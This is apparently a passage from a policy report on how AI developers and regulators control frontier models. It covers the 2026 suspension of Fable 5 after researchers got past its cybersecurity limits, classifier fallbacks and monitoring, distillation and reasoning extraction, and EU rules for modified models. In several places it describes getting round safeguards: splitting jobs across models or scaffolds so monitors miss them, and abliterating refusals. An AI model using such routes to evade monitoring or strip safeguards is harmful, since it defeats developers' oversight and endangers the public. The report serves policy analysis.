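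The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's cybersecurity limits. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. Other models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

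This is an argument about marginal risk, like the one OpenAI made for gpt-oss. The argument is stronger here because the government was reacting to specific outputs that weaker models could also produce. But Anthropic did the comparison itself, and the argument doesn't show that the next way past the limits will be equally harmless.

On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. Poireault (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government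 standoff*.

Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score each such failure on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

The Amazon finding would presumably have scored low on at least the first of these criteria. An agreed scale could help a government decide whether a model needs a new filter or should come off the market. But Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, some of which sell their own models and would benefit from a lenient scale.

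Hosted models also have a drawback for deployers. Companies that had built on Fable 5 lost access without notice because of other people's actions. With an open-weight model, they could have kept running their own copies. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish their users' nationality.

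### How the limits have changed since

On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology limit. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's tests. After the change, Fable 5 could explain a blood test or help a doctor with a clinical question.

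Requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic admitted that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Better restrictions are hard to design because harmless and harmful projects can involve the same work. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the germ it protects against.

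Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September and loosened the cybersecurity limit. Customers can now use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but not to write programs that exploit them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises users of its programming tool about 60 per cent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity classifiers. Part of that drop comes from permitting work that Anthropic used to block, so it doesn't mean the classifiers are 60 per cent more accurate. They still respond more often than those on Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1.

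| Subject | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Attack and vulnerability work goes to Opus 4.8 | Finding flaws in source code allowed; testing break-ins and writing exploits still go to an Opus model |
| Biology and chemistry | Nearly everything goes to Opus 4.8 | Everyday health and basic biology allowed; research goes to Opus 5 |
| Distillation | Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 | Stronger measures against copying |
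| Building leading AI models | Hidden loss of quality, replaced within days by visible fallback to Opus 4.8 | Not mentioned in the launch announcement |

The current version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as before, with one underlying model offered as Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology limits, and as Mythos, which is for organisations that Anthropic has checked. Organisations apply through either a cybersecurity or a life sciences verification programme. Anthropic developed the life sciences programme with the US government, and it lifts only the biology limits.

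Customers have got several limits loosened without breaking them. AI researchers complained and got a visible limit within two days. Biologists waited two months for a partial change, and professionals can now apply for the rest. For a deployer with a legitimate use, complaining or applying may be easier than getting round a classifier, but only if the developer listens. AI Dungeon players also complained loudly in 2021, and many of them eventually left.

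### Carrying ability out by distillation

Customers can't download Fable 5, but they can save its answers and use them for distillation, which means training another model (the student) to produce similar answers. Interconnects suggests that answers that include the model's reasoning are especially useful, because they show the student how to reach a result as well as the result itself.

The student model ends up on the customer's own computers, where Anthropic can't monitor it or apply its classifiers. If the customer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can get an ability that Anthropic had offered only through a service it controlled.

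Fallback limits what the student can learn from Fable 5. If Opus 4.8 answers the questions about viruses, the student learns about viruses from Opus. But Fable 5 still uses its full abilities to answer ordinary programming and reasoning questions, and a competing developer would probably want those abilities most. A student that became very good at programming might also get better at hacking, even if it had never seen an answer about hacking.

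Anthropic says that distillation often happens on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts, which makes it hard to spot. In February, it blamed three Chinese developers for 16 million exchanges. If these had been split evenly among 10,000 accounts, for example, each would have made 1,600, which a busy programmer could match in ordinary use. The model's developer has to notice that the accounts resemble one another, perhaps because they ask similar questions or pay in similar ways.

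Lambert doubts parts of Anthropic's account because the company has published too few details. If the Chinese developers had paid for Claude and used it as intended, Lambert would have little sympathy for Anthropic, even though its terms ban such use. Lambert suspects that they instead found ways to extract reasoning that Anthropic tries to hide, and that Anthropic couldn't fully prevent this without making its models worse. Anthropic's later changes partly fit that suspicion. With Fable 5.1, it blocked a publicly documented way of extracting Claude's reasoning, but only for new accounts at first, because the change would disrupt some existing customers' software.

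### What hosting lets a developer do

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the controls that a developer keeps over a model it hosts but loses over downloaded copies. Anthropic used most of these controls on Fable 5 within three months.

**Monitoring.** Anthropic's policy at launch was to keep all requests and answers for 30 days, even for business customers who had paid for more privacy. It wanted to detect attacks spread over many requests, each of which might look harmless.

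Anthropic can check that an organisation does security or medical work before giving it Mythos, so it doesn't have to judge a request by its wording alone. But checking a few selected organisations is much easier than checking everyone, as the June order showed. These checks also don't prevent an approved employee from misusing the model or sharing a password.

Anthropic replaced the AI-development limit within days and trained a new cybersecurity classifier in less than three weeks. Because Anthropic could revise the limits later, it could release Fable 5 with crude ones. It estimates that waiting for more precise biology limits would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

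Switching Fable 5 off took hours and cut off every customer at once, but it could not retrieve what the model had already written.

The developer still can't see why a customer asks a question or what the customer does with the answer. A request to find flaws in a program looks the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. A deployer can also divide a job among several companies' models, or use a scaffold that sends Fable 5 only the innocent-looking parts. Each company then sees too little of the job to recognise it.

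Anthropic is also giving up some of its ability to see how customers use the model, because they disliked the 30-day rule. Under a new system, large organisations will keep the records in their own cloud storage, and by default their own staff will do any human review. Anthropic says it will still be able to detect misuse automatically. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no records kept. This is a reasonable concession to a hospital or a bank, but it would be less reasonable if the person in charge of reviewing the records were also the one misusing the model.

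### Tiered access

Toh and Jain would extend this kind of control to the whole industry. They propose three tiers:

| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Teaching and basic use, with deliberately limited ability | Anyone, anonymously; open weights are appropriate |
| AI for Exploration | Research, business and experiments | Registered users, with stricter checks as ability rises |
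| Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable systems and the most consequential work | Vetted organisations, with full records and no downloads |

Four things determine a system's tier: how capable it is, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences are in its field, and what it is for. The highest of the four decides:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, purpose).

A very capable model would therefore go in the top tier even if its developer sold it as a tutor.

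Anthropic lets everyone use a very capable model but restricts some subjects, while Toh and Jain would restrict access to the model itself. On a plain reading, their rules would put Fable 5 in the top tier and end its sale to the general public. That would remove the dependence on classifiers, which can miss a cleverly worded request, but it would also deny the model to the many people who use it for harmless tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet.

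Taking the highest of the four scores can also put weak systems in the top tier. Toh and Jain count financial market operations among the serious fields and would place any system for operational use there in the top tier, so a small model that helps a bank settle trades could face the same rules as Mythos 5. The scheme would also do little about models people have already downloaded, or models from countries that don't take part.

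The best feature of Toh and Jain's proposal is that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would assign the tiers by checking developers' evidence against published criteria. Anthropic currently decides which subjects to restrict and, for the most part, which customers to trust. In biology, it has a commercial interest in giving more people access, so customers have some reason to believe it when it keeps a limit. An outside judge would be most useful in AI development, where the people Anthropic restricts include its competitors.

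## The European Union's compute rule for modified models

Under the European Union's AI Act, a deployer who modifies someone else's model can become legally responsible for the result, but this will rarely happen. The European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, generally expects it only when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Removing a model's refusals or restoring a withheld ability usually takes far less computation.

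The rule applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The "provider" of such a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. In the Act, a "deployer" is someone who uses an AI system, so the Commission calls a person or company that alters another's model a "downstream modifier".

### From "significant change" to one third

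The Act acknowledges that people can turn existing models into new ones by modifying them, but it doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A deployer can work through them in four steps:

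1. Check that the original is a general-purpose model. The usual signs are that its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (single calculations) and that it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, however much computation it took.
2. Ask whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risk that comes with the most advanced models. The Commission borrowed this idea from EU product rules, under which a major overhaul can turn an old product into a new one.
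3. Compare the computation. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original training computation.
4. If the developer hasn't published the original figure and the deployer can't estimate it, use a fixed limit instead.

The fixed limit depends on whether the original model counts as one with systemic risk. The Act presumes that it does if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. In exaFLOP (one exaFLOP is 10^18 calculations), the limits are:

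| Original training computation | Type of original model | Deployer becomes the provider above |
|---|---|---|
| Known or possible to estimate | Any | one third of the original |
| Unknown | Systemic risk | about 3.3 million exaFLOP (a third of 10^25 FLOP) |
| Unknown | Other general-purpose | about 33,000 exaFLOP (a third of 10^23 FLOP) |

The fixed limit is usually stricter than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose a developer trained an ordinary general-purpose model with a million exaFLOP and kept the figure secret. A deployer who couldn't estimate it would have to stay below 33,000 exaFLOP, about a tenth of the 333,000 allowed if the figure were known.

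The Commission set the limit as a fraction of the original model's training computation because the same change takes more computation on a larger model. Training on a given set of documents takes roughly ten times as much computation if the model has ten times as many parameters. A fixed limit would have been stricter for people who modify large models.

Factors other than compute also affect whether a company counts as a model's provider. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through the developer's service, the developer may count as the one who modified it, because it still controls the parameters. A site such as Hugging Face doesn't become the provider of a model that someone else developed and uploaded. If a developer outside the EU has clearly ruled out use of its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there takes on the provider's duties,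 even if it hasn't changed the model.

### The duties that follow

A deployer who becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document the modification (but not the original model), adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. A deployer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A deployer who releases the modified model under a free and open-source licence, without charging for it, doesn't have to document the modification or appoint a representative.

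These duties concern transparency and copyright. Even if the rule covered everyone who removes the refusals from a small open-weight model, the duties would not require them to restore the refusals or test how the modified model behaves.

The duties are heavier if the original model had systemic risk. The modified model then counts as having systemic risk too, and the deployer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission's reason is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. That reasoning seems to leave smaller modifications to the original developer's risk assessment.

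### What has changed since July 2025

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and uses its formal powers when those aren't enough, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

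Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The office has also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It isn't public whether any company that received a request became a provider by modifying someone else's model.

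The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the articles that define systemic risk and set out providers' duties. The one-third indicator also appears unchanged. It is in the guidelines rather than the Act, so the Commission could lower it without new legislation. The Commission has said that few modifications currently reach the threshold and that it may revise its approach as deployers use more computation.

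### The calculation for a restored ability

The experiment in which Maiwald and colleagues restored a protein model's knowledge of viruses shows how far computation and effect can diverge. A common estimate of training computation is

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

because each token (here, one amino acid) takes about two calculations per parameter to process and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The largest model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 315 billion tokens:

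6 × 3 billion × 315 billion = 5,670 exaFLOP.

| | ExaFLOP | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 5,670 | 100% |
| One-third line | 1,890 | 33.3% |
| Restoring the withheld ability | 14 to 24 | 0.25 to 0.42% |

A deployer could have restored the ability nearly 80 times before reaching the rule's compute threshold. The rule may not apply to this model, since its training took only about 6 per cent of the computation usually used to identify a general-purpose model, and it produces proteins instead of language. But the same arithmetic is not specific to biological models.

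OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b generates language. At $2 per chip-hour, the $1 million budget in OpenAI's worst-case test would buy about 24 per cent of the compute used in the model's original training. If the chips were similar to those used originally and ran as efficiently, an attacker could spend the whole budget making the model more dangerous without reaching the Commission's compute threshold for modified models.

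For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to changing the parameters. A scaffold or an ensemble may therefore add nothing to the count, however much it improves the results. Abliteration does change the parameters, but it involves almost no training, so it adds very little.

Several deployers can also modify a model one after another, each building on the last one's work. If three deployers each added a fifth of the original training computation, the final model would have been trained with 60 per cent more computation than the original. On a plain reading of the guidelines, none of the three would have exceeded the threshold.

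The one-third figure is only an indicator, and the European Commission insists on judging each case individually, so it could argue that a small modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But a deployer could point to the Commission's *General FAQ*, which states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original computation.

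The AI Act has a separate rule for AI systems, the finished products that companies build around models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that new duties can arise when someone puts a system designed for a low-risk use to a high-risk one. A company that turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants could fall under this rule even if it only added a scaffold. The rule depends on what the system is for, so it might not cover someone who restored a dangerous ability and published the model with no stated purpose. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

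### The case for a high threshold

A deployer can usually work out from its cloud bill how much computation it used, without a lawyer to interpret "significant change" or a laboratory to test for it. It can also know before it starts work whether the rule will apply. This certainty helps a small firm that fine-tunes a model on dental records a lot, because finding out whether a law applies can be expensive even when it doesn't.

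Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. To cover the protein experiment, the Commission would have to set it below about 0.25 per cent of the original computation. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent, so a threshold that low would also cover much ordinary work by hospitals, law firms and translators. It would still miss abliteration and scaffolds. No threshold based on computation can separate the dentist's assistant from a model retrained to help with poisons, because the two modifications can take the same amount of computation.

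The high threshold also suits the duties attached to it. A deployer who has used a third of the original computation has probably added a lot of data, so requiring a copyright policy and a summary of the data makes sense. The rule works reasonably well for deciding who should do this paperwork but poorly for finding people who have removed a limit, and the EU needs other rules for that.

### Who should carry the duty

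Williams and colleagues compare three approaches: direct duties on deployers, duties on the original developers, and no new regulation beyond guidance and clearer liability law.

A regulator could place duties directly on deployers who modify a model, such as testing it for new dangerous abilities and reporting incidents. But deployers are numerous and varied, and many know too little about the original model to judge how their changes have affected it. Compliance costs would also burden small companies more than large ones. Williams and colleagues would therefore limit such duties to deployers who are likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

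A few large developers would be easier to supervise than thousands of deployers, and they have more money and know their own models. A regulator could make them add safeguards or restrict some kinds of modification. But a developer can't predict everything deployers will do, and one that feared punishment for deployers' actions might forbid harmless changes too. If a deployer got past the developer's safeguards, the regulator might have no power over that deployer.

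Relying on guidance and existing liability law would leave the most room for innovation, but Williams and colleagues doubt it would be enough. They recommend starting with voluntary guidance for developers and deployers, and including modification risks in any regulation of developers. Governments would add duties for selected deployers only if developers' safeguards left too much risk. The EU's approach is similar, but it selects deployers by how much computation they use.

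Williams and colleagues use the certification of aircraft modifications as one of their comparisons with other industries. A company that wants to make a major change to another manufacturer's aircraft design, such as converting a passenger jet to carry freight, needs a regulator's approval, known as a supplemental type certificate. Regulators judge whether a change is major by its effect on such things as weight, balance and structural strength, not by its cost. Even a cheap change can be major if it weakens the wing.

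In AI, this approach would apply to a $79 modification that restored a dangerous ability, but not to a million-dollar one that taught a model Estonian. But it works in aviation partly because every aircraft has a registration number and a mechanic must sign for the work. Nobody registers copies of an open-weight model, and a deployer can modify one at home without anyone knowing. An effect-based rule would therefore mostly reach companies that sell their modified models openly.

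### Testing for changed abilities

The Commission has already commissioned research on an effect-based test. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider comparing the original and modified models directly, either on their overall abilities or on their answers to individual questions, and estimating the change from indirect signs, such as the amount of computation and data used for fine-tuning.

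Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that an overall score hides. Suppose both models get 80 of 100 questions right, but only 65 of these are the same questions. Their scores are identical, but on 30 questions only one of the models is right.

The result depends heavily on which questions the testers choose. When EdgeRunner removed most of its military model's refusals, the model answered far more of the veterans' questions, but its results on other military tasks barely changed. A regulator that tested only general military knowledge would have found almost no difference.

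Testing would also cost more than reading a cloud bill, and a small firm might not know which dangerous abilities to look for. The test could miss an ability that appears only with a better scaffold or a larger token budget. As a sensible compromise, the original developer or the AI Office could supply a short, standard set of tests, and only deployers whose models failed it would face a full assessment. This would still depend on deployers running the tests honestly and on the regulator keeping some questions secret so that nobody could train a model to pass.

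### Liability for foreseeable modifications

The Commission's guidelines interpret only the AI Act and don't change liability law. A court can hold someone liable for harm without first deciding how much computation makes a new model. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others can be liable as if it had made the product. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which probably covers many hobbyists on Hugging Face.

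It is harder to decide whether the original developer should be liable when a deployer removes a limit. A developer that releases a model knowing that a free program can remove its refusals in minutes can hardly claim that it didn't foresee the result. It has a better defence if restoring a removed ability took a skilled team and rare data. The legal standard would also affect whether developers test their models before release. Developers liable only for risks they knew about would have a reason to avoid a worst-case test like OpenAI's. Extending liability to risks they should have discovered would remove that reason.

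The EU has adopted a foreseeability test for one kind of abuse. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the amending regulation, the ban applies to a provider whose system was meant to generate such material. It also applies to a provider that lacks reasonable safeguards if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification". A deployer breaks the ban by using any system to generate such material, including one whose safeguards it has circumvented.

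This ban applies regardless of the amount of computation used, so it can reach an app built with a scaffold or a few minutes of fine-tuning. The meaning of "significant technical modification" is less clear. A program such as Heretic changes a model's parameters, which sounds significant, but the user only has to type a line or two. If courts judged significance by the change to the parameters, developers of open-weight models could disclaim responsibility for most of what people do with modified copies. If they judged it by the user's effort, developers would have to anticipate any modification that somebody had automated.

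Liability deters people only if someone can find them and prove what they did. In the earlier invented example, an investment fund stood to gain $2 million by removing a limit from an open-weight model and had a 2 per cent chance of being caught. Damages would have to reach about $100 million for the fund's expected loss to match its gain. Liability is a stronger deterrent for a company that sells a modified model under its own name, because an injured customer knows whom to sue. An anonymous uploader has little to fear and may have no money to pay damages.

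### Licences and export controls

The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some duties only if the licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A developer whose licence forbids modification, or allows only non-commercial use, loses the exemption. The European Commission still accepts proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. It also lets developers verify users' identities before a download, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

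A developer could therefore ban the use of its model for biological weapons without losing the exemption. The ban might help the developer argue in court that it had acted responsibly. But like Meta's ban on military use of Llama, it would mostly restrain companies that worry about lawsuits. Courts also might not enforce it if a model's parameters can't be copyrighted.

Export controls carry heavier penalties than licences, and a government can enforce them without relying on copyright. They work best while the developer still holds the only copy. The US order of June 2026 took Fable 5 offline within hours because Anthropic ran the model on computers it controlled. A government could also require a developer to get permission before publishing the parameters of a very capable model.

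Governments have little control over a model once its parameters are published. US export rules generally don't apply to information that anyone can already obtain, and a January 2025 rule that would have restricted exports of the most advanced models' parameters exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule. Even a stricter law could not retrieve copies from other countries, and the AI Office would have the same problem if it ordered the recall of an open-weight model.

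Governments can also restrict exports of the chips used to train models. This may slow a rival state that wants to train a leading model from scratch. But it would hardly hinder someone restoring a withheld ability on the scale of the protein experiment, which needed the equivalent of one rented chip for 12 to 20 hours.
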